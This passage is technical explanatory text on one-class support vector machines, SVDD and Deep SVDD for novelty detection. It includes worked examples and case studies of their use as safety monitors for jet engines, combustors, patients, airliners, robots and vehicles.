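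$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jK(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The double sum equals $\|w\|^2$, so training finds the permitted average that lies closest to the origin. The machine then accepts an input $x$ as normal if

$$\sum_i \alpha_iK(x_i, x) \ge \rho.$$

Any training point whose multiplier is strictly between 0 and the cap lies on the boundary, so its score gives the value of $\rho$.

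The method works only if a hyperplane can separate the images from the origin. Schölkopf and colleagues show that one always can with a Gaussian kernel. Each image has length 1, because $K(x, x) = 1$, and any two images are less than 90° apart, because $K(x, z)$ is always positive. Without a kernel, the boundary may fail to enclose the data. For readings of 9, 10, 11 and 15, the boundary is at 9, and the machine accepts every higher reading, however large.

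### What nu controls

Suppose there are 1,000 training points and $\nu = 0.05$. Each multiplier is then capped at $1/(0.05 \times 1{,}000) = 0.02$. The multipliers add up to 1, so at least 50 of them must be above zero, and the points they belong to are the support vectors. A point outside the envelope has positive slack, which forces its $\beta_i$ to zero and its multiplier to exactly 0.02. At most 50 points can have a multiplier that large, so at most 50 training points can lie outside the envelope.

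The parameter $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training points outside the envelope and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues prove this result, called the nu-property. They also prove that both shares approach $\nu$ as the training set grows, if no single input value has a positive probability and the kernel is smooth. They illustrate the property on artificial two-dimensional data with a main body of points and a few extra ones in a corner.

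| $\nu$ | Kernel width $s$ | Training points outside | Support vectors | Distance of the hyperplane from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 47% | 59% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 3% | 24% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 38% | 65% | 0.48 |

With the settings in the top row, the corner points had almost no effect on the envelope. Either a smaller $\nu$ or a narrower kernel increased their effect.

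The parameter $\nu$ limits how many training points the envelope leaves out, whether or not they are faulty. If all 1,000 readings come from a healthy engine, $\nu = 0.05$ will still leave out close to 50 of them, provided the training set is large enough for the limit to be accurate. When $\nu$ is 1, every multiplier equals $1/n$, and the score is the average kernel value over all the training points. This average is a Parzen window estimate of the data's density, so the envelope is the region where the estimated density exceeds a threshold.

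Schölkopf and colleagues applied the one-class support vector machine to the test images of the US Postal Service digits, adding each image's label as ten extra inputs so that a mislabelled digit would stand out. Most of the 20 images it ranked as most abnormal were oddly written or had the wrong label. The machine had trained on these same images, so the experiment shows that it can find oddities in a dataset but does not test whether it can recognise new kinds of failure.

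### Enclosing the data in a sphere

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin set out fully in 2004, starts from a different picture. It looks for the smallest sphere in feature space, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, that contains most of the images:

$$\text{minimise } R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to } \|\phi(x_i) - c\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

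The same steps as before give $c = \sum_i \alpha_i\phi(x_i)$, with multipliers that add up to 1 and stay below the same cap. The dual is

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \alpha_iK(x_i, x_i) - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jK(x_i, x_j).$$

For the Gaussian kernel, $K(x_i, x_i) = 1$, so the left-hand sum is always 1. Maximising the rest means minimising the double sum, which is the dual of the one-class SVM. The two methods therefore find the same multipliers, and the centre of the sphere is the same vector as $w$. The decision rules agree as well. An input lies inside the sphere if

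$$\|\phi(x) - c\|^2 = 1 - 2\sum_i \alpha_iK(x_i, x) + \|c\|^2 \le R^2,$$

and rearranging this gives $\sum_i \alpha_iK(x_i, x) \ge (1 + \|c\|^2 - R^2)/2$, where the right-hand side equals $\rho$. Geometrically, all the images lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and both a hyperplane and a smaller sphere cut a round cap out of it.

The two methods differ for kernels that map inputs to vectors of different lengths, and also when there is no kernel. For example, no hyperplane separates the four readings $-1$, 0, 1 and 5 from the origin, because 0 is one of them. The smallest sphere that encloses them, which in one dimension is an interval, has centre 2 and radius 3. It runs from $-1$ to 5, so it accepts the empty stretch between 1 and 5. SVDD also scores inputs by their distance from the centre, so it ranks 2 as the most normal reading, although the nearest reading in the data is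 1 away.

### Slack and stray readings

If the reading of 5 is a recording error, slack may let the sphere exclude it. Suppose 300 readings are divided equally among $-1$, 0 and 1, and one more reading is 5. Without slack, the interval still runs from $-1$ to 5. With $\nu = 0.05$, it shrinks to run from $-1$ to 1.

A point outside the sphere still affects it, however, because the centre is an average of the points weighted by their multipliers, and a point outside has the largest multiplier allowed. If the stray reading is 50 instead of 5, the sphere excludes it, but the centre moves from 0 to 2.4. The interval then runs from $-1$ to 5.8, which again includes a wide stretch with no data.

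Schölkopf and colleagues prove that their one-class SVM has some protection against outliers in the training data. If the image of an outlying point moves a little way parallel to $w$, the hyperplane stays where it is. The point's multiplier is already at its cap, so the move changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, and $\rho$ changes in proportion. The hyperplane therefore doesn't depend on how far out the point lies in that direction, much as a median doesn't depend on the size of the largest value.

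For the Gaussian kernel, the result is weaker than it seems, because images must stay on the sphere of radius 1 and a small straight move parallel to $w$ generally takes an image off it, to a point that is not the image of any input. A real change to a training reading also moves its image sideways, which can turn $w$. But the kernel itself limits the damage. With a width of 2, the images of 5 and 50 are both almost perpendicular to the images of the ordinary readings, so replacing one with the other hardly changes the envelope.

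### Kernel width and the shape of the envelope

A Gaussian kernel can also remove the empty stretch from the envelope while keeping the reading of 5. The table shows what the machine accepts when fitted to the four original readings with no slack. The last column shows what it accepts when the threshold $\rho$ is lowered by 10%.

| Kernel width $s$ | Distance from the origin | Accepted readings | Accepted with a threshold 10% lower |
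|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | $-1$ to 5 | $-1.94$ to 5.94 |
| 2 | 0.64 | $-1$ to 1; 4.88 to 5 | $-1.33$ to 1.39; 4.21 to 5.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $-1$ to $-0.96$; 0; 0.96 to 1; 5 | $-1.15$ to $-0.79$; $-0.20$ to 0.20; 0.79 to 1.15; 4.84 to 5.16 |

The wide kernel gives the same interval as the plain sphere. A gap opens around 2 once the kernel width falls below about 3.8, and at a width of 2 the envelope has two parts. At a width of 0.5 it consists of small separate intervals, one for each training reading. With the original threshold, these intervals have almost no length, because all four readings are support vectors and lie exactly on the boundary. A new reading of 0.1 would raise an alarm, even though readings of 0 and 1 are both normal.

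We can't tell from the four readings which of these envelopes is right. If the engine idles near 0 and runs at full power near 5, a reading of 3 may occur during ordinary acceleration, or it may be a speed that operators avoid because the shaft resonates there. The choice of $s$ determines which envelope we get, so it should be based on knowledge of the engine.

A single width may also suit one part of the data and not another. In *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, Hussein and Anwar (2025) describe this problem for data whose density varies widely between regions. A width that connects the sparse readings of a rare operating mode can blur the boundary of a common one. One remedy they cover is to summarise the normal data as a set of typical points and build the feature space from those.

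SVDD can also learn from a few known faults by requiring their images to lie outside the sphere, again with slack. If 3 is a known fault, no interval can contain all four normal readings and exclude it, so the plain sphere has to break one of the requirements. With a Gaussian kernel, some sphere in feature space always meets all of them, because the images of different inputs are linearly independent. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) builds examples of faults into the kernel. Its methods clearly outperformed the standard one-class SVM, and they also outperformed a two-class SVM when there were very few such examples. A known fault improves the envelope mainly near that fault, so unfamiliar kinds of fault remain as hard to catch as before.

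### What the one-class margin measures

In a two-class SVM, a wide margin means that real examples of the two classes lie far apart in feature space. The margin of a one-class SVM, $\rho/\|w\|$, is instead the distance between the hyperplane and the origin. No anomaly lies at the origin, and with a Gaussian kernel no input maps there, because every image has length 1.

A larger one-class margin may therefore be worse for safety. Widening the kernel or raising $\nu$ can increase the margin without putting any distance between normal operation and failure. Of the envelopes around the four readings, the one with the largest margin (0.74) accepts the empty stretch between 1 and 5. As the kernel widens further, all the images move closer together and the margin approaches 1, its maximum. In the experiment with the corner points, raising $\nu$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the margin from 0.62 to 0.70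 because the machine left out 47% of its training data instead of 3%.

The distance between the hyperplane and the image of a given input is more useful because, for the Gaussian kernel, it converts into a certified radius in input space, as in the two-class case. A sensor error that shifts a healthy reading by less than this radius cannot cause a false alarm, but a real fault that causes an equally small shift will also go undetected.

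### False alarms and misses

Normal data are enough to estimate how often a monitor will raise false alarms. The estimate is the fraction of normal readings, set aside before training, that fall outside the envelope. The same readings can set the threshold. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) computes the detector's threshold from a second set of training data to match a chosen false-alarm probability. With 1,000 independent readings and a target of 1%, the threshold is set so that ten readings fall outside the envelope. The true false-alarm rate is then likely to be between about 0.5% and 1.7% if conditions stay the same.

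The share of failures that the monitor will miss depends on where failures fall, and the training data contain none. With the earlier interval from $-1$ to 5, the monitor misses 30% of failures if they are spread evenly between $-10$ and 10, 3% if they are spread evenly between $-100$ and 100, and all of them if they fall between 2 and 4. The four normal readings are consistent with all three cases.

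This also makes it difficult to choose $\nu$ and the kernel width by testing. Judged by false alarms alone, the best envelope would accept everything. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, generate artificial outliers spread evenly through a sphere around the data. The share of these that the envelope accepts is an estimate of the volume it covers, and they look for parameter values that keep both this share and the false-alarm rate low.

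Measuring the share of evenly spread artificial outliers that land inside the envelope is a sensible way to penalise a needlessly large one, but this share estimates the rate of real misses only if real failures are evenly spread too. It also becomes misleadingly low when there are many sensors. Suppose the envelope is a sphere and the artificial outliers fill a sphere twice as wide. With two sensors, 25% of the outliers land in the envelope. With ten it is 0.1%, and with 100 it is practically none. Most real failures start as small departures from normal operation, close to or inside the envelope, where the test places hardly any outliers.

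### A guarantee for a slightly larger envelope

The nu-property counts training points and says nothing directly about new ones. The narrow kernel in the earlier table accepts all four training readings and almost no others. For new inputs, Schölkopf and colleagues prove a bound on a slightly larger region, whose threshold is $\rho - \gamma$ instead of $\rho$. With a Gaussian kernel, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training set, the chance that a new normal input falls outside this larger region is at most of the order of

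$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}\log^2 n + T + \log\frac{n}{\delta}\right),$$

where $T$ is a term that grows with the total slack and is zero if there is none. A larger $\gamma$ improves the bound but enlarges the region to which it applies. As $\gamma$ approaches zero the bound becomes infinite, so it never covers the envelope that training actually produced. The practical advice that Schölkopf and colleagues draw from this is to use a threshold below $\rho$. The last column of the kernel table shows the effect, as each isolated point becomes an island with some room for new readings.

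The bound is too loose to certify a monitor. For the kernel of width 2, $\|w\|^2$ is 0.41, and lowering the threshold by 10% gives $\gamma = 0.041$. If these values stayed the same for a larger training set, the leading term would be about 4.3 with 10,000 readings, which is too large to limit a probability, and about 0.10 with a million. Both figures omit the constants, which would raise them. The proof also fixes the lower threshold before training, but in practice one would choose it after seeing $\rho$. Schölkopf and colleagues expected a bound for that case to have a similar form with larger constants, and called specific recommendations premature.

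Even a tight bound of this kind would limit only the false-alarm rate, because it covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. A few thousand held-out readings usually give a better estimate of that rate.

### Deep SVDD

Training a kernel method uses the similarities between all pairs of training points, which limits how much data it can handle in practice. A million readings produce a trillion similarities, which take up about 8 terabytes in standard double precision. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) lists this limit, the memory that support vectors take up, and the need to design features by hand as the reasons for moving to neural networks.

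Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel's fixed map with a network $\phi(x; W)$ and trained its weights $W$ to bring normal inputs close to a centre $c$. The simpler of their two versions of Deep SVDD solves

$$\text{minimise } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\|W^\ell\|^2,$$

where $W^\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on their size. The squared distance from the centre is the abnormality score. The other version has a "soft boundary": it minimises a radius and charges for points outside it, as SVDD does, and Ruff and colleagues prove that it keeps the limit of $\nu$ on the share of training points outside. Neither version needs to store training data, and the cost of training grows only in proportion to the amount of data.

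In kernel SVDD, the kernel fixes each input's position in feature space, and the method fits a small sphere around those points. A network that learns the mapping can also shrink the sphere by moving the points, most simply by mapping every input to the centre. All distances are then zero, the loss is at its minimum apart from the weight penalty, and the detector accepts everything. This failure, called hypersphere collapse, can arise in three ways, and Ruff and colleagues give a remedy for each.

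If the centre $c$ is learned along with the weights, training can set all the weights to zero and place $c$ at the network's constant output. To prevent this, $c$ is fixed before training at the untrained network's average output, which must differ from its output with zero weights.

Even with the centre fixed, a network can map every input to it if the network has bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Suppose a network with one input and the output $wx + b$ is trained on readings of 9, 10 and 11, with the centre at $c = 1$. Setting $w = 0$ and $b = 1$ maps every reading to the centre, even a reading of a million. Without the bias, the best weight is about 0.099. The training readings then land within 0.11 of the centre and a reading of 20 lands 0.99 away, so the detector can tell it apart from them. Deep SVDD networks therefore have no bias terms.

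Activation functions with a non-zero upper or lower limit also cause problems. A large weight can push a unit's output so close to this limit that it is the same for every training input, and the next layer can use that output as a bias. Ruff and colleagues recommend functions such as the ReLU, whose only limit is zero.

These rules exclude the most obvious constant maps, but a network can satisfy all of them and still ignore the sensor that matters. Suppose a regulated supply voltage always reads 10 in normal operation, while a bearing temperature varies. With $c = 1$, a network that outputs 0.1 times the voltage has no bias terms, ignores the temperature and has a distance of zero on every normal input. It would detect a fault in the voltage supply but miss every overheated bearing. This flaw is undetectable from the training data, because the loss falls whenever the network discards something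 that varies in normal operation.

### Results and later versions

Ruff and colleagues tested the method by training on one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and treating the other nine as anomalies. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten choices of normal class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, with the reconstruction error used as the abnormality score.

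| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM / SVDD, Gaussian kernel | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Kernel density estimate | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Autoencoder | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| Deep SVDD, soft boundary | 93.5% | 63.3% |
| Deep SVDD, simpler version | 94.8% | 64.8% |

Deep SVDD was clearly better than the kernel machine on digits. On photographs the two were equal on average, and both were close to chance when the normal class was birds. The kernel machine had an advantage because its kernel width was chosen to give the best results on a tenth of the test images, including anomalies. An operator without examples of failure could not choose the width that way. The photographs were also an easier test than early faults, because a truck differs from a frog in almost every respect, whereas an early fault may change one reading slightly.

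*MADCluster* (2025) argues that the rules against collapse, which fix the centre and exclude biases, can limit performance. It describes later methods that update the centre during training, including one that alternates between training the network with the centre fixed and the centre with the network fixed. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) objects that Deep SVDD takes its centre from an untrained network and its radius from a quantile of the distances, so neither is an optimal solution of the original problem. It also criticises the lack of any explanation for the detector's decisions, which matters to an engineer deciding whether to shut down a machine.

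*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) avoids collapse in a different way. A flow is a network that is invertible by design, so two different inputs can never have the same output. Training it to give the normal data a high probability under a bell-shaped distribution around $c$ amounts to minimising the average of

$$\|\phi(x) - c\|^2 - \ln|\det J(x)|,$$

where $|\det J(x)|$ is the factor by which the network stretches or shrinks volumes near $x$. The squared distance is the Deep SVDD loss. The logarithm charges the network for shrinking: if it shrinks volumes by a factor of 1,000, the loss rises by 6.9, and the charge grows without limit as the factor does. In the example with the voltage and the temperature, an invertible network could not discard the temperature. It also needs as many outputs as inputs, which is a constraint of its own.

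Published scores on image benchmarks can overstate what learning from normal data alone achieves. In *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024) examined the nine best methods on the one-class CIFAR-10 benchmark and found that none of them learned from one class only. The methods used images from other datasets as examples of anomalies, or started from networks trained to tell many labelled classes apart. Hayashi and colleagues want such methods removed from the comparison. An operator has no reason to refuse outside data that help, but the gain depends on how closely the data resemble the relevant faults, and a turbine maker may have nothing comparable to a large collection of labelled photographs.

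Hussein and Anwar divide continuing research on the kernel versions into three areas: making the boundary less sensitive to outliers in the training data, combining it with learned features, and speeding up training. The ramp loss, an example from the first area, stops increasing the penalty once slack passes a fixed limit. A stray reading of 50 is therefore penalized no more than one of 10 and does not pull on the boundary. However, the training problem no longer has a single best solution that an algorithm can reliably find, and the user has another parameter to set.

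Hussein and Anwar conclude that performance still depends heavily on the kernel, the loss settings and the threshold, which often take an expert to tune. They also conclude that few studies offer guarantees for contaminated training data or changing conditions. A fixed envelope becomes unreliable as normal operation drifts. Regular retraining reduces the false alarms but can hide a slow fault. If a bearing warms by a tenth of a degree each week and the monitor retrains weekly on the latest readings, the envelope may shift with the temperature, so that the bearing fails without an alarm.

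## One-class envelopes as monitors of safety-critical systems

Using a one-class envelope as a monitor requires connecting it to live sensors, choosing a threshold and deciding what happens when a reading falls outside the envelope. Researchers have tried this on jet engines, a gas-turbine combustor, hospital patients, airliners and robots. The envelopes were often good at detecting unusual behaviour but much less reliable for determining whether it was dangerous.

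### From sensors to an alarm

Before Rolls-Royce delivers a jet engine, it runs the engine from idle to full speed and back while gauges on the casing measure vibration. Each shaft shakes the casing at multiples of its own rotation frequency, and engineers plot the strength of that vibration against engine speed. An unusual curve may mean that a shaft is out of balance. Hayton, Tarassenko and colleagues built an envelope for these curves in *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra* (2000). They had data from 162 engines, of which 139 were normal and 23 had at least one abnormal feature in their vibration.

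They reduced each curve to ten numbers, the weighted average vibration in each of ten speed ranges. This allows learning from few engines but can hide a narrow spike within a range. They trained a one-class SVM on 99 of the normal engines and kept the other 40 for validation. To choose the width of the Gaussian kernel, they started with a narrow one, which overfits the training engines, and widened it until the training and validation engines gave similar results.

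With $\nu = 0.1$, the envelope could leave out at most 9 of the 99 training engines. It left out 11 of the 40 validation engines (28%) and accepted 2 of the 23 abnormal ones. Hayton and colleagues call the separation very good, and it may well be good enough for ranking engines for inspection, which is how the test engineers used it. An automatic alarm with this threshold would flag more than a quarter of healthy engines, although with only 40 validation engines, the true rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 44%.

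The right response to an alarm depends on how soon harm could follow and whether there is a safe alternative. Engineers can take their time examining an engine on a test bed, but an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) say in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers should plan the response together with the monitor. The plan should state what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm and how to correct its cause. The plan supports the safety case, which is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

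### Turning a score into a probability

Setting the threshold from held-out healthy data is hard in a small study, which has few readings to spare, and a single odd reading can distort the result. In *Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Support Vector Machines*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues tested an alternative on an industrial combustor. They recorded the fuel-gas pressure and two measures of the flame's light, and computed two features for every 64 milliseconds of each signal. Partway through each recording, they changed the fuel flow to make the combustion unstable.

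For comparison, they also trained a one-class SVM in the usual way on 80% of the normal windows and set the threshold at the highest abnormality score among the other 20%. In one recording, that 20% was only eight windows, and one of them had a high score. This raised the threshold so far that the alarm came five windows after the fault began.

Their alternative trains on all the normal windows and sets the threshold with artificial data, as follows.

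1. Scatter points evenly through a sphere around the normal data. Its radius is twice the average distance of the data from their centre.
2. Measure the distance from each point to the nearest real reading. Label the point normal if this is less than 0.9 times the typical spacing between neighbouring readings, and abnormal if it is at least 1.5 times that spacing. Discard the points in between.
3. Compute the SVM's abnormality score for 200 points of each kind, and sort the points by score.
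4. Give each normal point the value 0 and each abnormal point the value 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, average the two, and repeat until the values never fall as the score rises.

The last step is isotonic regression. If six points, sorted by score, have the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so both become their average, 0.5. The result is a step function that converts any score into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when that number exceeds 0.5.

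This number is a probability only if half of all readings are abnormal and the abnormal ones surround the normal data evenly, as in the artificial set. If real faults looked like the artificial ones but only one reading in 10,000 was faulty, a calibrated value of 0.99 would mean a probability of about 1% that the reading is faulty. The threshold of 0.5 is a sensible boundary, but an operator should not read a value of 0.5 as an even chance of failure.

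The table gives the window in which each monitor of the combustor first raised an alarm.

| Recording and sensor | Fault begins | Usual threshold | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, gas pressure | 42 | 47 | 43 |
| First, light from one chemical | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| First, all light | 42 | 45 | 44 |
| Second, gas pressure | 57 | 61 | 57 |
| Second, light from one chemical | 57 | 60 | 57 |
| Second, all light | 57 | 45 (false alarm) | 58 |

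The largest gain is four windows, or about a quarter of a second. On the first recording, the AUROC also rose, from 85–92% to 94–96%. Calibration can explain little of this rise, because it preserves the order of the scores apart from ties. The larger training set and a different rule for choosing the kernel width probably account for most of it.

Clifton and colleagues also used 3,000 sets of vital signs from 40 patients at a cancer hospital in Oxford, where ward staff had recorded heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure every four hours. After training on 500 normal sets, the calibrated monitor detected 97% of the abnormal sets and accepted 94% of the normal ones, compared with 92% and 90% for the usual method. The test included 203 abnormal and 2,297 normal sets, so the calibrated monitor raised about 197 correct alarms and 138 false ones, while the usual method raised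 about 187 correct alarms and 230 false ones.

The labels came from the manual system that hospital staff already used to decide which patients needed a review, so the test measures how well the envelope reproduces that system's results, not whether it can predict that a patient will deteriorate. A single envelope for all patients also doesn't account for the differences between them. A heart rate of 50 may be normal for one patient and a sign of serious trouble in another.

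Clifton and colleagues argue that false alarms from such monitors are far worse than misses. A false alarm can force an aircraft to land early or bring a senior doctor to a healthy patient, and staff ignore monitors that raise too many. They cite a study in which 84% of patient-monitor alarms were judged false. A miss is less serious, they say, because the monitor is usually one of several overlapping protections. That is true only if another protection would catch what the envelope misses. There may be no such protection against an unfamiliar kind of fault, which is the main reason to use an envelope.

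### Unusual flights and dangerous flights

Airlines search flight recordings for "events", in which a reading such as airspeed exceeds a fixed limit, but analysts look only at the most severe ones. *Detecting Abnormalities in Aircraft Flight Data and Ranking their Impact* (Smart, 2011) applied one-class SVMs to 1,518 descents by Boeing 757s into one British airport. A separate SVM assessed the aircraft's state at each of 24 heights, from 10,000 feet to the ground, using readings such as airspeed, pitch and flap setting. Another SVM combined the results to rank the flights.

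Flight-data experts identified 63 flights that an airline's safety department would want to know about. Only 20 had an event of the highest severity, so analysts would not have looked at the other 43. The better version of the method's ranking placed an average of 53 of the experts' flights in its top 63. The method also found an aircraft that was unstable almost all the way to the ground, although its record wrongly listed no events.

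These figures overstate the method's performance, because Smart chose the settings that put the most of these 63 flights at the top. A much simpler score, based on how many standard deviations each reading was from its average, put 44 of them in the top 63. So most of the benefit seems to come from checking many readings at many heights rather than from the SVM.

Some of the highest-ranked flights were not on the experts' list. In three of them, the speedbrakes (panels on the wings that slow the aircraft) appeared to stay open all the way to the ground, which the airline prohibits. A faulty sensor caused these abnormal recordings, so the flights themselves may have been normal. In most of the others, the crew had extended the flaps or landing gear early, and Smart calls these descents "more unusual than unsafe".

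The ranking also missed some dangerous moments. One aircraft touched down with its nose very low, which can buckle the nosewheel, but the flight ranked 126th in one version and 343rd in the other because the rest of its descent was fairly ordinary. Another flight had a valid ground-proximity warning at 363 feet but ranked 114th and 203rd.

### What counts as an error

In *Model-free robot anomaly detection*, Hornung, Urbanek and colleagues (2014) built a fault detector for a robot arm from 63 readings and commands, including torques, currents and temperatures. They rejected a one-class SVM, partly because it needs too many support vectors. Instead, they made one map of the states that the robot visits in normal operation and another that fills the unvisited space with spheres. They used the two maps to supply normal and abnormal examples for an ordinary two-class SVM, which is fast enough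 to check the robot 1,000 times a second.

The researchers could not damage the arm to create real faults, so they changed its speed, load or controller, or gently hit it. The table gives the percentage of time points at which each method raised an alarm.

| Change to the robot | Map of visited states | Map of unvisited states | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Faster movement | 19.8 | 15.1 | 0.001 |
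| Slower movement | 16.5 | 27.1 | 0.01 |
| Different controller | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Different load | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brief collisions | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The SVM detected all the collisions, and its figure of 1.3% is low because each one was brief. The changes in speed are harder to interpret. Hornung and colleagues introduced them as substitutes for faults and say that the SVM failed to identify them. They then trained an extended version of the detector at two speeds, tested it at a third, and counted the lack of alarms as a success. Both views are reasonable, because a faster movement is a fault only if it was not commanded.

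### Hard cases

An envelope may exclude a legitimate but rarely used operating mode. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training readings come from a backup pump. With $\nu = 0.05$, the envelope may leave out up to 500 readings, so it can exclude all 100 from the pump and raise an alarm whenever the pump starts. One remedy is to train a separate envelope for each mode, much as Smart did for each height, but choosing the right envelope then requires knowing which mode the system is in.

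Any monitor that keeps relearning from recent data can miss slow wear, such as in a bearing that warms by a tenth of a degree each week. Clifton and colleagues describe retraining an engine's model after each flight that the current model accepts. This keeps sudden faults out of the training data, but not gradual ones. An operator can keep the original envelope running alongside the updated one. The original will raise an alarm once enough wear has built up, but it will also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as warmer weather. Hornung and colleagues included no gradual faults in their robot tests and left them to future work.

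A faulty sensor can also produce readings that stay inside the envelope. If a bearing normally runs at 70 degrees and its temperature sensor sticks at 70, an envelope for temperature alone will accept every reading while the bearing overheats. Adding shaft load as a feature may reveal the fault, because 70 degrees would be unusual at full load. Adding the variation in temperature over the past hour may also reveal it, because a real temperature fluctuates. The designer has to think of such features in advance, since the healthy data don't show that they will be needed.

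Readings that are each normal can also be dangerous in combination. In one of the descents Smart studied, the crew had the speedbrakes open at 2,500 and 2,000 feet with the flaps extended beyond 10 degrees. The airline prohibits this combination, although either setting is acceptable alone. A monitor that checks each reading against its own range would miss it. A kernel envelope that covers both readings could detect it, but not if crews had often broken the rule in the training data. When engineers already know a combination is dangerous, a written rule is more dependable. No envelope can detect a danger that its inputs do not reflect, such as another aircraft on the runway.

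### From an envelope to a safety claim

Claiming that an envelope contains only safe states requires evidence about unsafe states, which a simulator can supply. For example, a developer can simulate a vehicle many times, label each run by whether it ends in a collision, and fit an SVDD sphere to the safe runs. The developer then takes $n$ new unsafe runs and shrinks the sphere until it excludes them all, which gives a candidate safety region.

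If those $n$ runs are independent and come from the same distribution as future unsafe runs, the probability that the region accepts more than a share $\varepsilon$ of future unsafe runs is at most

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

The region can accept more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all possible unsafe runs only if none of the $n$ test runs was among the share $\varepsilon$ closest to the centre. With $n = 299$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability of this is 5%. About 300 unsafe runs are therefore enough for 95% confidence that the region accepts at most 1% of unsafe runs.

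The bound holds even if the sphere fits the data badly. If some unsafe runs lie near the centre, the sphere shrinks to almost nothing and the monitor raises an alarm most of the time. The weak point is the assumption that the simulator produces the same kinds of unsafe run, in the same proportions, as the real system will. The bound does not cover failures that nobody simulated. It also requires independent runs, so 299 readings from a single crash cannot be counted as 299 runs.

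Conformal prediction, a general method for obtaining such bounds, similarly requires its calibration data and future data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) note that successive readings from a moving vehicle violate this requirement, as do changed conditions. A more robust version allows a limited change in the data, but the changes in their experiments always exceeded that limit.

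### Predicting danger instead of novelty

Lin and colleagues use a simple simulation to show that unfamiliar conditions can be safe. A neural network balances a pole on a moving cart, and a run is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. They vary gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the pole stays up even though the motion looks very unlike the training runs, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity would be pointless.

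Their own monitor predicts where a vehicle will be over the next five steps. It finds the shortest predicted distance to an obstacle and subtracts the required distance. If the shortest distance is 0.5 metres and the requirement is 0.3, the spare clearance is 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm if the spare clearance is smaller than an allowance for prediction error, which it sets so that a share $1 - \delta_t$ of its past errors were no larger. After each step it updates

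$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the allowance turned out too small and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used a target $\delta$ of 0.1 and a rate $\gamma$ of 0.005. Each failure then lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one step in ten fails.

This gives a guarantee that holds however the data change. Over $T$ steps, the average failure rate of the allowance is at most about $0.1 + 21/T$, which is 20.5% for 200 steps and 11% for 2,100. But the guarantee covers only the average, so the failures could all occur just before a crash. The monitor also needs error-free information about the vehicle's state and the obstacles, so a faulty sensor can also make it fail.

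The table gives the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct. The first test used a small simulated car that steered through a corridor using 21 laser range measurements. In training, the race car shared the track with one other vehicle.

| Test | No allowance for error | Adaptive allowance | Adaptive allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
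| Small car, training conditions | 40%, 93% | 90%, 56% | not tested |
| Small car, five measurements missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

The figures in the last column show how the predictor performed after the researchers had retrained it on runs that it had predicted badly, so it had already been trained on the new conditions. Before this retraining, it predicted only 56% of the violations when measurements were missing.

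Predicting violations comes closer to what an operator wants to know, but it requires a definition of danger and a model of how the system behaves over time. Both are available for a car that must not hit a wall, but they may not be for an engine that could fail in a way nobody has seen. In that case, an envelope around healthy readings is still a reasonable choice.

### Current runtime monitors and guidance

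Guidance for cars and aircraft centres on the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from the car industry and appears in the 2021 taxonomy of driving automation from the standards body SAE International. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's 2024 guidance recommends training data that represent this domain and stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data.

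Hodge and colleagues explain that a system needs both checks because the claims in a safety case hold only inside the operational domain, so somebody has to know when the system leaves it, and because the trained model covers that domain imperfectly. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the model to recognise it. An alarm about a rare but legitimate input can be useful because the model is more likely to be wrong there.

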